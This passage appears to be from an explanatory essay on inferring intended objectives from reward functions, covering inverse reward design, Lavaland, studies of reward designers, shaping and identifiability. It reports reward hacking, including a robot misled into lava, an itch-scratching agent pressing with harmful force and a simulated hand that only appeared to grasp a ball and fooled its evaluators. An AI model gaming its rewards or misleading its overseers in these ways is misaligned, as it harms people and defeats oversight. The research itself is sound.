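As with the meter that doubles every reward, a shared bias imposes no cap if the robot knows about it and can undo it. It does impose one when the bias makes the ratings the same for things Alice would rate differently, or when the robot doesn't know where the bias applies.

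Asking several language models instead of one may not help much, because they make similar mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models, used as judges, were worth about two independent votes. If each pair of judges has correlation c, the average of n judgements is as accurate as the average of n/(1 + (n − 1)c) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.44, nine judges would be worth about two independent ones, and a thousand would be worth less than 2.3.

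The most extreme case is a model that supplies its own ratings. In one common method, an answer earns a reward if it matches the majority of the model's own answers to the same problem. This can work for a while, but in one run the share of correct rewards fell from 80% to 48% within about 260 steps while the reward kept rising. An outside check that makes different errors can overcome this problem. In one study, researchers also checked whether the majority answer had a proof that the proof checker Lean accepted. A model trained this way averaged 35.40 on nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 for training with the true answers.

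## How should an agent infer the designer's intention from a written reward function?

Alice's program is a report with errors, such as the 0 for lava. The robot can allow for these errors if it knows how designers write such programs. Designers usually try a reward function, watch what the robot does and change the numbers until the behaviour looks right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore treat the finished function as evidence of the behaviour the designer wanted in the situations she considered. They call inferring r* from this evidence "inverse reward design".

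People do something similar in conversation. Someone who hears that some of the apples are red usually concludes that the others aren't, because a speaker who meant all of them would have said "all". The robot can interpret a program in the same way, by considering why a sensible designer would write it.

### From program to objective

The robot first needs to know how likely Alice is to write each program, given what she wants. Let G(r*, r̃) be the average return, measured by r*, that the robot would earn in the training environment if it acted on r̃. The training environment is the one Alice had in mind and tested, here the lawn with dirt paths. The model assumes that she is exponentially more likely to write programs that lead to better behaviour there:

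P(r̃ | r*) = exp(β G(r*, r̃)) / Z(r*)

Z(r*) is the sum of exp(β G) over all the programs she could have written, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The number β expresses how good a designer the robot takes her to be. At β = 0 she picks a program at random, and as β grows she almost always picks one that leads to the best behaviour. Bayes' rule then gives the robot's belief about r* after it has read the program, called the posterior:

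P(r* | r̃) ∝ P(r*) × exp(β G(r*, r̃)) / Z(r*)

where P(r*) is the prior, its belief beforehand.

Suppose the lawn has two routes to the target, one over six squares of dirt and one over three squares of grass. The target is worth 10 to Alice, and each square of dirt takes away 1. The robot considers it equally likely that each square of grass takes away 3 or 1. Her program sends it over the dirt. If grass takes away 3, the dirt route is worth 4 to her and the grass route 1. If grass takes away 1, the dirt route is still worth 4 but the grass route is worth 7. Suppose also that half the programs she could have written send the robot over the dirt and half over the grass. From her program, the robot should then infer odds of e³ᵝ to 1 that grass takes away 3 rather than 1.

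| β | Robot's confidence that Alice minds grass by 3 | Bits from the program |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 57% | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 82% | 0.31 |
| 1 | 95% | 0.72 |
| 2 | 99.8% | 0.98 |

Alice here acts as a binary channel, like the faulty sensor, with an error rate of 1/(1 + e³ᵝ). β can be interpreted only relative to the scale of the rewards, because multiplying every true reward by ten has the same effect as multiplying β by ten.

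Two objectives that differ only in how bad lava is have the same G and the same Z, because there is no lava on the lawn and so no program leads the robot onto it. The program therefore doesn't change their relative odds. The robot infers that the 0 carries no information about lava, without being told that the 0 was a default.

By the same reasoning, the robot ignores most of the detail in the numbers that Alice did think about. Any score below −2 for grass sends the robot over the dirt, so it draws the same conclusion from −3, −2.5 and −300. This loses no information about r* if the model is right, but it does if Alice chose −3 because she minds grass exactly three times as much as dirt.

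### A program as β demonstrations

The difficult part of the calculation is Z(r*). To compute it, the robot has to plan a route for every program Alice might have written, and it needs a separate sum for every candidate objective. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two shortcuts. One replaces the full set of programs with a random sample. The other replaces programs with routes, and it rests on a standard model of demonstrations, in which a person shows the robot a particular route with probability

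exp(true return of the route) / N(r*)

where N(r*) is the sum of exp(true return) over all possible routes. If the person gives β independent demonstrations with an average return of G, the probabilities multiply to

exp(β G) / N(r*)ᵝ

Only the denominator differs from the formula for programs. So the robot can run Alice's program in the training environment and learn from the resulting behaviour as if she had demonstrated it β times. On the two-route lawn, this gives the same answer as the original formula. Each imagined demonstration gives odds of about 20 to 1, and two give about 400 to 1. In larger environments, the answers can differ.

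The substitution makes sense because, in this model, a program matters only through the behaviour it produces in training. A robot that is more confident in Alice's skill treats her program as equivalent to a larger number of demonstrations.

### Lavaland

The experiments used a simulated grid called Lavaland, where a robot moves in four directions over dirt, grass, lava and target squares. The true objective is to reach the target quickly, keep off the grass and avoid lava. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. In both, neighbouring squares tended to be of the same kind. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measured the share of test runs in which the robot touched lava. They compared a literal robot, which maximised the written function, with robots that inferred r* using each of the two shortcuts.

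There were four versions of the task. In two of them the robot could tell the kinds of ground apart, and the written function was chosen at random:

- **Side effects.** The robot had a separate indicator for lava. The designer's weight on it made no difference in training, so the inferring robot did not trust it.
- **Reward hacking.** Two sensors each reported dirt, grass or target, and in training they always agreed. On the test maps lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other. A literal robot whose function relied on the fooled sensor headed for the lava. To the inferring robot, a function that relied on the other sensor was just as likely to be what the designer meant, so it went to a target that both sensors recognised.

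In the other two versions, the robot had no labels for the ground. It saw each square as 50 numbers, drawn from a bell-shaped distribution that depended on the kind of ground. The designer wanted to give +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and forgot that lava might exist. In the raw-observation version, she fitted a weighted sum of the 50 numbers to these scores, using 1,000 examples of the three familiar kinds of ground. In the classifier version, she trained a program to label each square as dirt, grass or target and attached the scores to the labels.

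The inferring robots touched lava less often than the literal one. Results were similar with raw observations and ready-made indicators, even though the robot had not been given any concept of lava. Reward functions that penalised the unfamiliar numbers in the raw observations of lava fitted the training behaviour as well as the designer's function did, so the robot was unsure about those numbers and kept away.

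All the robots did much worse with the classifier. The literal robot had a good chance of finding at least one lava square that the classifier had labelled as target. The inferring robots also had a harder problem, because labelling is not a weighted sum of the raw numbers. They had to simultaneously find weights that explained the behaviour and work out how uncertain those weights were.

### Acting on the uncertainty

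Inference alone does not keep the robot off the lava. A robot that maximises its expected reward acts as if the true reward were the average of the rewards it considers possible, weighted by their probability. If it thinks lava is equally likely to be good or bad, and by the same amount, the average is 0. Alice's program also gave lava a score of 0, so the robot still drives in.

The robots in Lavaland therefore sampled candidate objectives from the posterior and looked for the route with the highest worst-case reward across them. Taking the worst case separately for each step worked better than taking it once for the whole route, because the sample could then include one candidate that penalized lava and another that penalized a different hazard, rather than needing a single candidate that penalized every hazard.

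A worst-case planner also needs a reference point. If every candidate reward function gives 0 for standing still, the robot will move only when moving is better than standing still under every candidate, so a little uncertainty can keep it from moving at all. If every candidate gives 0 for some other action instead, the robot will favour that action just because it is the reference point. The behaviour that the written function had produced in training worked best as a reference, and it led the robot to prefer routes like the ones Alice had approved. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this worked because the test maps were similar to the training maps, and they expect the right choice to vary with the situation.

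In the paper's example, a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar also avoids a giant pot of gold. The paper says the posterior would probably be better used to ask the designer follow-up questions. The method is also slow outside small grids because it solves a planning problem many times. It considers only weighted sums of features, so it can't find Alice's real objective unless one of those sums is close to it. It also assumes that designers make independent random errors, which the paper did not test on people.

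The robot also has to know what was in the training environment. If Alice tested on lava and was content for the robot to cross it, but the robot thinks she never saw lava, it will make a needless detour. If it wrongly thinks she tested on lava, it will assume she approved of crossing it when she had only failed to consider it.

### One formula for many kinds of feedback

Nothing in the formula for P(r̃ | r*) is special to programs. Jeon and colleagues write it for any choice c that a person makes from a set of options C:

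P(c | r*) = exp(β G(r*, c)) / Σ exp(β G(r*, c′))

where the sum runs over every option c′ in C. To use it, the robot needs to know what the options were and which behaviour each one stands for, because only behaviour has a return.

| What Alice does | What she chose from | Behaviour her choice stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Writes a reward function | Every function she might have written | What the robot would do with it in training |
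| Compares two routes | The two routes | The route she picked |
| Demonstrates a route | Every route she could have shown | The route she showed |
| Pushes the robot's arm | Every push she could have given | The planned path, bent by the push |
| Switches the robot off | Switching off or doing nothing | The path so far, then standing still |
| Gives an instruction | Every instruction in use | Any path that obeys it, chosen at random |

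On a lawn with only two routes, most of these give the robot the same evidence. Alice can write a program that leads over the dirt, pick the dirt route in a comparison or drive it herself, and for a given β each gives the robot odds of e³ᵝ. With more routes, the evidence differs. If there are a hundred and she never makes mistakes, a demonstration shows that her route is at least as good as the other 99, but a comparison shows this for only one other route. A comparison between two routes that both reach the target gives no information about how much she values the target.

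Jeon and colleagues justify the exponential form of the probabilities by imagining a person who settles for good enough, so that her choice falls short of the best one by ε on average. Of all the distributions that fit this description, the exponential one has the highest entropy, so it adds the fewest further assumptions about her. A larger ε corresponds to a smaller β.

The robot often has to guess which options Alice was choosing from, and a wrong guess can mislead it about what she wants. If a locked gate kept her off the grass, a robot that thinks the gate was open will conclude from her demonstration that she dislikes grass. When she writes a reward function instead, the robot has to guess which functions she would have thought of.

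An agent doesn't have to guess which reward functions the designer considered if it chooses the options itself. In the active inverse reward design of Mindermann and colleagues, the robot asks the designer to choose from a small set of reward functions. It looks for the set where the designer's choice should reveal the most about r*, the reward function the designer actually wants. Checking every possible set would take too long, so the robot starts with one function and keeps adding whichever raises the expected information most. In simulations, this method did as well as a search through 10,000 random sets.

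The simulated tasks were choosing among 100 flights described by 20 features, and finding a way through a grid with 20 hot or cold objects. The main experiments had a million candidate objectives, so identifying the right one takes 19.9 bits of information. Picking one of five functions gives at most 2.3 bits, so even with ideal questions and error-free answers, it would take nine rounds to identify the objective. The simulated designer answered 20 questions. The advantage of well-chosen questions over random ones grew over the rounds, presumably because a random question rarely addresses the little that is still uncertain.

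Mindermann and colleagues also tried questions that a person could answer with a slider. The robot fixes the weights of most features and asks the designer to set one or a few others. For example, it might fix the weight on stops at zero and ask the designer to set the penalty for an overnight flight. Questions about a single feature worked well.

In all these tests, the simulated designer had a β of 0.5 and the robot assumed that value. With real people, the robot would have to guess β. It learns slowly if its guess is too low and becomes overconfident if its guess is too high. Suppose Alice's β on the two-route lawn is 0.5 but the robot assumes 2. The robot then expects her program to mislead it in about 1 in 400 cases, when the real rate is about 73 in 400.

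### How good are designers?

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 people who had recently written a reward function. Twenty-two had refined it by trial and error, and 18 had judged it by watching what the trained agent did. This supports the basic idea of inverse reward design, that a finished reward function reflects the behavior its author saw and approved.

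The same researchers then watched 30 people each spend an hour designing a reward function. All had studied or used reinforcement learning, and 17 were doctoral students. The task took place on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. An agent has 200 steps and should spend as many as possible not hungry. Eating stops its hunger for one step, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it becomes thirsty again with a probability of 10% at each step. A reward function for this task is four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Participants chose the numbers, a learning algorithm and its settings, trained agents, and submitted their best attempt. The ten best submissions would earn a bonus.

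Booth and colleagues knew the true objective, so they could check whether the best policy under each person's reward function was also best for the task. It was for 25 of the 30 functions when food and water were in adjacent corners, but for only 14 when they were in opposite corners. So 53% of these experts wrote a four-number reward function that failed in at least one layout.

One participant set the reward to 1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 when it was only hungry, −0.35 when it was only thirsty and −1 when it was both. The best policy under this reward function is to stand at the water and drink forever, because the agent keeps collecting the 0.3 and never risks walking back from the food while hungry and thirsty.

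That participant had ranked the four states from best to worst and assigned rewards to match. At some point, 83% of the experts reasoned this way. Only 30% mentioned cumulative reward, which is what the agent maximises. Nearly all (97%) added rewards for intermediate steps, although every available algorithm could learn the task without them.

If Alice's program led to the better of two routes as often as these designers' programs passed in the easy layout, 83% of the time, her β on the two-route lawn would be 0.53 and her program would carry 0.34 bits. But the same designers' programs passed only 47% of the time in the hard layout, so a person's β must vary with the situation. It also depends on which situations the person tested. The food and water moved whenever a participant trained a new agent, so someone who trained four agents saw at most four of the twelve layouts.

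A low β also fails to capture the kind of mistake the designers made. Ranking states in isolation is a systematic error, so averaging reward functions from more designers with the same habit would not remove it. The error also undermines inference from behaviour. A robot that treats endless drinking as a demonstration draws the wrong conclusion, while one that reads the four numbers as a ranking at least learns that its designer's favourite state is to be fed and not thirsty. Booth and colleagues suggest building knowledge of people's typical errors into inverse reward design.

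Some errors come from the learning algorithm, because designers write part of a reward function to suit the algorithm, and that part has little to do with r*. Of the 22 participants who had tried several functions and submitted one that worked in the easy layout, 15 had earlier tried another that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. With one of these algorithms, one person's discarded function scored 138,092 and their submitted function scored 1,031. In a separate test of 5,196 functions, changing the discount factor for later rewards from γ = 0.99 to 0.8 produced a ranking almost unrelated to the original one (a correlation of 0.07).

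People without this training may not be much worse. In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) studied 15 people, most of whom had never taken an AI course. The participants watched videos of a robot moving a suitcase, a robot stacking blocks and a self-driving car collecting a passenger. They had to specify each behaviour once as a goal, by listing the facts that should be true at the end, and once as a table of rewards.

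| Study | Correct goals | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Main study, 15 people | 18% | 47% |
| Videos that highlight facts as they change, 5 people | 73% | 67% |
| Suitcase task only, rewards for facts without actions, 15 people | 67% | 67% |

The goals in the main study were wrong mostly because people included conditions that held only partway through the task, such as the robot holding the suitcase. A reward table can allow for such intermediate steps, but participants still found rewards harder to write. Rewards took them about 80% longer than goals, and they rated the workload at 12.7 out of 20, compared with 9.4 for goals. Most participants preferred writing goals.

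Another 15 people saw a finished specification and picked the matching behaviour from three videos. They were right 91% of the time for rewards and 93% for goals. So people recognised the behaviour a reward function would produce far more reliably than they could write one, which favours methods that let a designer react to behaviour. The tasks were small and involved no chance, and Rani and colleagues call their results preliminary.

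Better tools can also raise β. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to tune eight weights in a reward function for a simulated lunar lander so that it matched an expert's preferences between pairs of video clips. Five saw the returns their weights gave each clip. The other six also saw a score from −1 to 1 for how well those returns agreed with the expert's preferences. Agents trained on the final reward functions landed on the pad 20% of the time in the first group and 63% in the second. The score only summarised comparisons that the first group could check pair by pair, so it seems to have helped people use the evidence they had. The groups were tiny, and results varied widely within each. Even with the score, participants adjusted their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 without it.

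### Leaving the numbers blank

In these studies people often understood the task but chose the wrong numbers. In *Programmatic Reward Design by Example*, Zhou and Li (2021) let the designer write the structure of the reward program and leave the numbers blank. In one task, an agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The designer lists the events that matter, including picking up the key and dropping it, but not the reward for each. If the reward for picking up the key is larger than the penalty for dropping it, the agent can keep collecting reward by doing both forever and never open the door.

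The designer can add constraints, such as that no event may earn more than reaching the goal. An algorithm then searches for reward values under which the best behaviour is indistinguishable from an expert's demonstrations. Unlike the functions in Lavaland, these programs need not be weighted sums of features. A few demonstrations were enough for complex tasks.

*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) divides the work similarly. The designer first uses a guided workflow to identify which outcomes she cares about, and her answers to preference questions then narrow down the weights.

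### Language models as interpreters

When the written reward function gives no information about something, such as lava, the robot has only its prior. A language model's knowledge of people might provide a better prior. Recent work has tested how well language models infer what people leave unstated, but mostly from instructions or demonstrations rather than from a finished reward function.

In *GRACE* (2025), language models write a reward function that explains an expert's demonstrations, without being given a description of the task. They revise it over many rounds, and the final versions were accurate on demonstrations the models had not seen. Because the reward function is written as code, the designer can read and correct it.

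More often, a model gets a short description of the task and writes the reward function itself. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compared six such systems and developed two better ones. Each system trains agents on the reward functions it writes, then uses the results to revise those functions. Two of the researchers watched the trained agents and rated whether each agent did the task and whether it did so in the way one would expect. On simple robot-arm tasks, the ratings of success agreed well with the benchmark's own score (a correlation of 0.78). The correlation was 0.36 for robots that assist patients and 0.26 for humanoid robots.

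Nine of 67 agents trained to walk or crawl earned at least 75% of the benchmark's reward, but the raters found all nine unnatural. An agent that was supposed to scratch a patient's itch scored well even though it once pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. The descriptions specified the goal but little about how to reach it. The benchmark's own reward functions had the same gap, so two hand-written policies could earn similar rewards, one by hopping backwards and the other by rocking in place.

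Agents that act directly on instructions also often fail to infer what the instructions leave out. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, gave 16 models 205 simulated requests with unstated requirements, such as protecting someone's privacy or avoiding an irreversible step. The models could discover these requirements by exploring the simulation. In February 2026, the best model passed 48.3% of the scenarios. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested five coding-agent set-ups on vague instructions for running computer systems. When an instruction didn't make clear which system it was about, agents often acted on the wrong one, and hints about how much damage an action could do had little effect.

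*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a written list of grading criteria in Bayesian terms, as a single estimate of what its author had in mind when many versions would fit. A model in training can exploit the difference between the written criteria and what the author had in mind. The literal robot in Lavaland similarly mistakes one possible reward function for the only one.

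Models may be able to infer more than they normally do. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) examined requirements that a good answer had to meet. Only 23.3% could be inferred from the user's question alone, but 95.5% could be traced to the surrounding material, such as a convention that all the examples followed. Models often missed these requirements when they answered directly. When told to extract the requirements first, a model recovered 94.4% of a set it had not seen and contradicted fewer than 0.5%.

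## What does even the exact reward function leave open?

Alice's robot took the same dirt path whether her program scored grass at −3 or at −300. Infinitely many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal, so a designer who tests her program by watching the robot learns only that she wrote one of those functions. An agent that can read the exact reward function knows which one she wrote, but not whether another would have expressed her wishes better. In a new place, these functions can make very different behaviour optimal.

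### Rescaling and shaping

The simplest change that preserves the best policy is to multiply every reward by the same positive number. This scales every return by that number, so the order of the returns stays the same.

Potential-based shaping is less obvious. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state, called its potential, with 0 for states that end the episode. Then replace the reward for moving from s to s′ by action a with

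R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Take a world with three states: a start, a dirt path and a target that ends the episode. The robot can cut straight across the grass to the target or go by the path. Let γ be 0.9, and give the start a potential of 5 and the path a potential of 20.

| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Start → path | −1 | −1 + 0.9 × 20 − 5 = 12 |
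| Path → target | 10 | 10 + 0.9 × 0 − 20 = −10 |
| Start → target | 6 | 6 + 0.9 × 0 − 5 = 1 |

With the original rewards, the path has a return of −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8 and the shortcut has 6. With the shaped rewards, the path has 12 + 0.9 × (−10) = 3 and the shortcut has 1. Shaping lowers both returns by 5, the potential of the start, so the path is still better by 2. The path's potential cancels out because the robot gains 0.9 × 20 when it enters the path and loses 20, also discounted by 0.9, when it leaves. Someone who read only the shaped program might conclude that Alice hates the robot stepping from the path to the target, because that step has a reward of −10.

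A change that looks safer can do more harm. If Alice subtracts 5 from the original reward for every move, the penalty applies twice on the longer path. The path's return falls to −1.5 and the shortcut's to 1, so the robot cuts across the grass.

Designers use shaping to speed up learning. It avoids the pacing loophole that Levina and colleagues described, because it subtracts reward when the robot retreats. Without discounting, a robot that walks in a circle gains no net reward from shaping.

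An observer cannot tell from an expert's behavior which potential, if any, the expert's reward function includes. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), this holds however rich the data is, even when the expert's occasional lapses follow a known formula. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to environments with continuous states and actions.

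### When the world changes

Shaping preserves the best policy whatever effects the robot's moves have, but many other changes to the reward function preserve it only in a particular environment. Suppose the grass shortcut earns −50 instead of 6. The path is still the best route, so the robot behaves as before. But if a flood closes the path and the robot can stand still for a reward of 0, it crosses the grass under the original function and stands still forever under the new one.

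Two reward functions can even give every action the same average reward and still disagree about which action is best once the odds change. Suppose a risky move takes the robot to the target half the time and into mud the other half, while a safe alternative earns 4 under both functions. One function gives 10 for the target and 0 for the mud, and the other swaps these rewards. The risky move averages 5 under both, so it is the better choice. Then Alice fits better tyres, and the move reaches the target nine times in ten. Its average becomes 9 under the first function and 1 under the second, so the safe alternative is now better under the second.

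Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove that such disagreements have no limit. Pick any average reward for the move in the new world, such as −100. Some function gives that average and still matches the original in the old world. To find it, call the rewards for target and mud x and y and solve

0.5x + 0.5y = 5 and 0.9x + 0.1y = −100

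The answer is x = −126.25 and y = 136.25. The same method works simultaneously for every action whose outcome probabilities have changed, even slightly. A reward function learned from behaviour in a simulator therefore carries no guarantee when it is used on real ground that is slightly more slippery. The proof requires rewards that depend on where a move leads. This particular freedom disappears if rewards depend only on the state and the action.

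A robot that has read Alice's program knows exactly what x and y are. But before she changed the tyres, Alice could not have learned from watching the robot that she had x and y wrong. An engineer is unlikely to type 136.25 for mud, but a function fitted to data can easily contain such a number.

### Which sources leave less open?

Skalse and colleagues compare sources of evidence by the reward functions they fail to separate. Treat a source as a rule f that turns a reward function R into everything the agent could ever observe from that source. Two functions with the same f(R) stay indistinguishable forever. A source f is no more ambiguous than a source g if

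f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

for every pair of reward functions. It is strictly less ambiguous if the reverse does not also hold. Whenever the agent could compute g's data from f's, f is no more ambiguous than g, which is the data-processing inequality in another form. So f gives at least as many bits about the reward function as g, whatever the agent believed beforehand.

The sources below are listed from least to most ambiguous. The agent has unlimited data from each, and "noisy" choices follow the exponential formula from inverse reward design, with a known β.

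| Source | What stays open | Enough to plan in |
|---|---|---|
| The function itself | Nothing | Any world with the same states and actions |
| The reward for every move the agent can make | Rewards for moves it can never make | Worlds with the same possible moves |
| The return of every whole episode | Also shaping, if the starting potential is 0 | Worlds with the same possible moves |
| Noisy comparisons of whole episodes | Also shaping with any potential that all starting states share | Worlds with the same possible moves |
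| A noisily rational person's behaviour | Also any other shaping, and any change that keeps each action's average reward | The same world |
| Perfect behaviour | Any change that keeps the best actions best where the person goes | The same world |

Every source in the table is good enough for an agent that will stay where it learned. Skalse and colleagues find this reassuring, since the agent rarely needs the one true function. Reading the program helps when the robot later meets moves that were impossible before, such as a step onto lava. But Alice had no chance to check the rewards for those moves by watching, so r̃ is the poorest guide to r* for the rewards that can only be learned by reading the program.

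Noisy comparisons rank surprisingly high because the noise itself carries information. If Alice chooses between making a move and stopping just before it, and picks the move with probability P, the reward for the move is

R = (1/β) ln(P / (1 − P))

If β = 1 and she chooses an option 88% of the time, its reward is about 2. If she never made mistakes, or made them equally often no matter how much was at stake, her answers would show only which option she preferred.

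A ranking of outcomes may not be enough to determine the robot's choice when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose Alice ranks the target above dirt and dirt above lava. Rewards of 10, 4 and 0 fit her ranking, and so do 10, 6 and 0. If the robot must choose between dirt and a coin flip for target or lava, the coin flip is worth 5 on average under both functions. The robot should therefore take the coin flip under the first function and dirt under the second.

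These results assume unlimited data. To learn a reward of 2 to within about 0.1, the robot would need Alice to answer the same question roughly 950 times. If the gap were 20, she would give the unexpected answer about once in 485 million times, so direct comparisons would in practice never show how much worse she finds lava than dirt. The theorems also assume that she chooses by the formula, which Skalse and colleagues consider unlikely of any person.

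Two sources together leave less open than either alone if each settles something the other doesn't. But most sources share the same gaps within one world, so it can help more to observe a person in several worlds. If a robot learned the average reward of Alice's risky move with the old tyres and with the new ones, it would have two equations for x and y and could solve them.

### Goals that no reward function expresses

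Some goals have no exact reward function r*, at least of the usual kind, called Markov. A Markov reward function computes each reward from only the current state, the action and the next state. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, define a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of the paths an agent might take. For each definition, they prove that some worlds have tasks that no Markov reward function can express.

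Abel and colleagues give the example of a robot that should go all the way round a grid, either clockwise or counterclockwise. Suppose both policies earn the highest possible return. Both visit every square, so either move must be optimal on every square. Any mixture of the two policies is then also optimal, including stepping back and forth forever.

Giving one direction more reward doesn't help. The policy of going the other way is then suboptimal, so reversing its move on some single square must improve it. A robot that paces back and forth at that square would score higher than one that goes round in a direction Alice accepts.

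The robot has to remember which way it was going. If its state includes the direction of its last move, a reward of 1 for continuing in that direction is enough. Reward machines can provide this memory, as *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) notes, but the designer still has to know what the robot should remember.

Abel and colleagues also found an efficient way to decide, for any finite world and any task of their three kinds, whether a reward function can express the task. A policy's return is a sum of rewards, each weighted by how often and how soon the policy collects it. Requiring one policy to beat another therefore sets a linear inequality on the unknown rewards, and a standard algorithm either solves all the inequalities together or shows that they conflict. They also tested random sets of acceptable policies in small worlds, with 200 sets per setting,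 and nearly every setting included some sets that no reward function could express. The share of sets that could be expressed fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

Their results also imply that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of several worlds even though no single function suits them all. This is a problem for a designer who doesn't know where her robot will work. Alice might be able to write one reward function that suits the lawn and another that suits the beach, but not one that suits both.

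It is harder to say how common such tasks are outside toy worlds, but some sound quite ordinary. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines tasks with several objectives, tasks where risk matters, and "modal" tasks, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does, such as always keeping a way back open. Markov rewards cannot express most tasks of each kind.

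*The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) explains that Bowling and colleagues' five axioms are the four classic axioms of expected utility and a fifth about delay. The fifth is roughly that putting off two outcomes by one step shrinks the difference between them by the discount factor. The paper also points out that Markov rewards are popular largely because they fit the standard algorithms for planning and learning. Where Alice's wishes break the axioms, r* can at best stand for the reward function that comes closest to them. A robot could then have all the information about r* and still not do quite what she wants.

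### Wishes or mistakes?

Behaviour is evidence about what a person wants only if the agent knows something about how the person gets from wanting to doing. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call this link the planner. It takes in a reward function and puts out a policy, and it includes all the person's biases and blunders. The agent sees only the policy. Suppose Alice always walks round the lawn on the dirt path:

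| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| To keep off the grass | She does what she wants |
| To walk on the grass | She always does the opposite of what she wants |
| Nothing in particular | She takes the path whatever she wants |
| To make exactly the moves she makes | She takes whatever is best at this moment |

All four explanations predict every step she takes. Any reward function can fit any behaviour, because there is always a planner that would produce that behaviour from that reward function. Watching her on more lawns would help if the robot knew she was rational, as with the tyres. Here it doesn't, so each explanation can be extended to cover what she does on a new lawn.

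A scientist would normally choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that outputs the planner and the reward function together. Applying the planner to the reward function yields the policy and takes only a short extra step, so no explanation can be much shorter than a description of the policy. The explanations in the last two rows of the table are hardly longer than that, since each consists of the policy and a line or two of code. The true explanation is probably longer, because it also has to specify all of Alice's biases, down to details such as how far an irrelevant number she has just seen changes what she would pay for chocolate. Flipping the sign of both the planner and the reward function, as in the second row, adds almost nothing to the program's length.

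The paper acknowledges that its argument depends on the programming language used to measure program length. In a contrived language, the true explanation could be the shortest of all. The result holds for languages in which operations like flipping a sign are short. The claim that the true explanation is longer than the degenerate ones is a conjecture, supported by examples and by the long failure to find a simple theory of human rationality.

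Suppose the robot assigns probability q to Alice always doing the opposite of what she wants, and has no prior idea whether she likes grass. It can then learn at most 1 − H₂(q) bits about whether she likes grass from all her walks together. That limit is 0.531 bits when q = 0.1 and zero when q = 0.5, which is roughly the value a preference for short programs would suggest.

Writing a reward function is also behaviour that has to be interpreted. Alice's 0 for lava could be an oversight or an instruction, and the mutual information between r* and r̃ is undefined without an assumption about how designers turn wishes into programs. Inverse reward design assumes that better programs are exponentially more likely. This is a form of noisy rationality, which Armstrong and Mindermann consider too strong an assumption because people's errors are systematic. But they don't think the problem is hopeless.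 People often agree when they judge each other's wishes and mistakes, so they must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone, and a robot might need only a few of these.

### What the evaluator thought she saw

An assumption about what a person believed when she gave her feedback could help. In a 2017 experiment, evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was meant to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but looked as if it was grasping it, and the evaluators approved. If the agent had known what the evaluators believed, it could have taken their approval as evidence that they wanted it to grasp the ball.

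Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, express this idea in algebra, describing an episode by a list of features, such as the amount of each kind of ground the robot crossed. The episode's true value to the evaluator is the sum of the features, each multiplied by how much she likes it. Her rating is the same sum calculated from the features she believes were present. The agent knows the real features and the believed ones, and has to find the multipliers.

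Suppose Alice always mistakes wet gravel for mud. She gives every square of either a −4, and the agent correctly concludes that mud is worth −4 to her. Wet gravel could be worth anything, because she has never knowingly rated it. Then she sees a blurry video of a square, thinks it is equally likely to be mud or wet gravel, and gives it −1. If the agent knows she was unsure to that degree, it can solve 0.5 × (−4) + 0.5 × y = −1 and find that wet gravel is worth 2 to her, without her ever having to see it clearly.

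In general, the ambiguity disappears if the true feature list of every possible episode is a weighted sum, possibly with negative weights, of feature lists that the evaluator has at some point believed in. If the agent has no prior knowledge about the multipliers, this condition is also necessary. If it knows something about them already, such as that left and right make no difference to her, a weaker condition can be enough. When the condition fails, the remaining ambiguity consists of every change to the multipliers that would leave all her ratings the same but alter the value of some episode.

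The agent needs to know Alice's beliefs, but Lang and Forré do not assume that anyone could write them all down. They prove that a rougher model of them is enough if it can represent every combination of values and ratings that the true model can, and itself leaves no ambiguity. They propose building one from the internal representations of a large pretrained model, which might contain the concepts people use to form such beliefs. The work is theoretical, and they had not tested the proposal.

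It also addresses only mistakes about what happened. In the main theory, Alice can always assign the correct value to what she believes she saw. If she is wrong about how much she minds mud, the agent will learn exactly the wrong value she gives it.

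## How many bits would a safe objective need?

Alice lost a robot because her program was missing one bit about lava. Marklund and colleagues, who used code length as an upper bound on how much a message conveys, also derive the minimum information about r* that r̃ must carry before a very capable agent can safely maximise r̃. This minimum can be a few bits or millions of terabytes, depending on what we assume about the world.

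### A threshold for catastrophe

In the model, an outcome is everything that follows from the agent's choice, and r* gives each outcome a value from −1 to 1. The designer sends a message about r*, and the agent builds r̃ from it. The agent then learns exactly how its environment works and picks the policy with the highest average r̃. Both reward functions are "consequentialist", meaning they score only the outcome, not how the agent brought it about.

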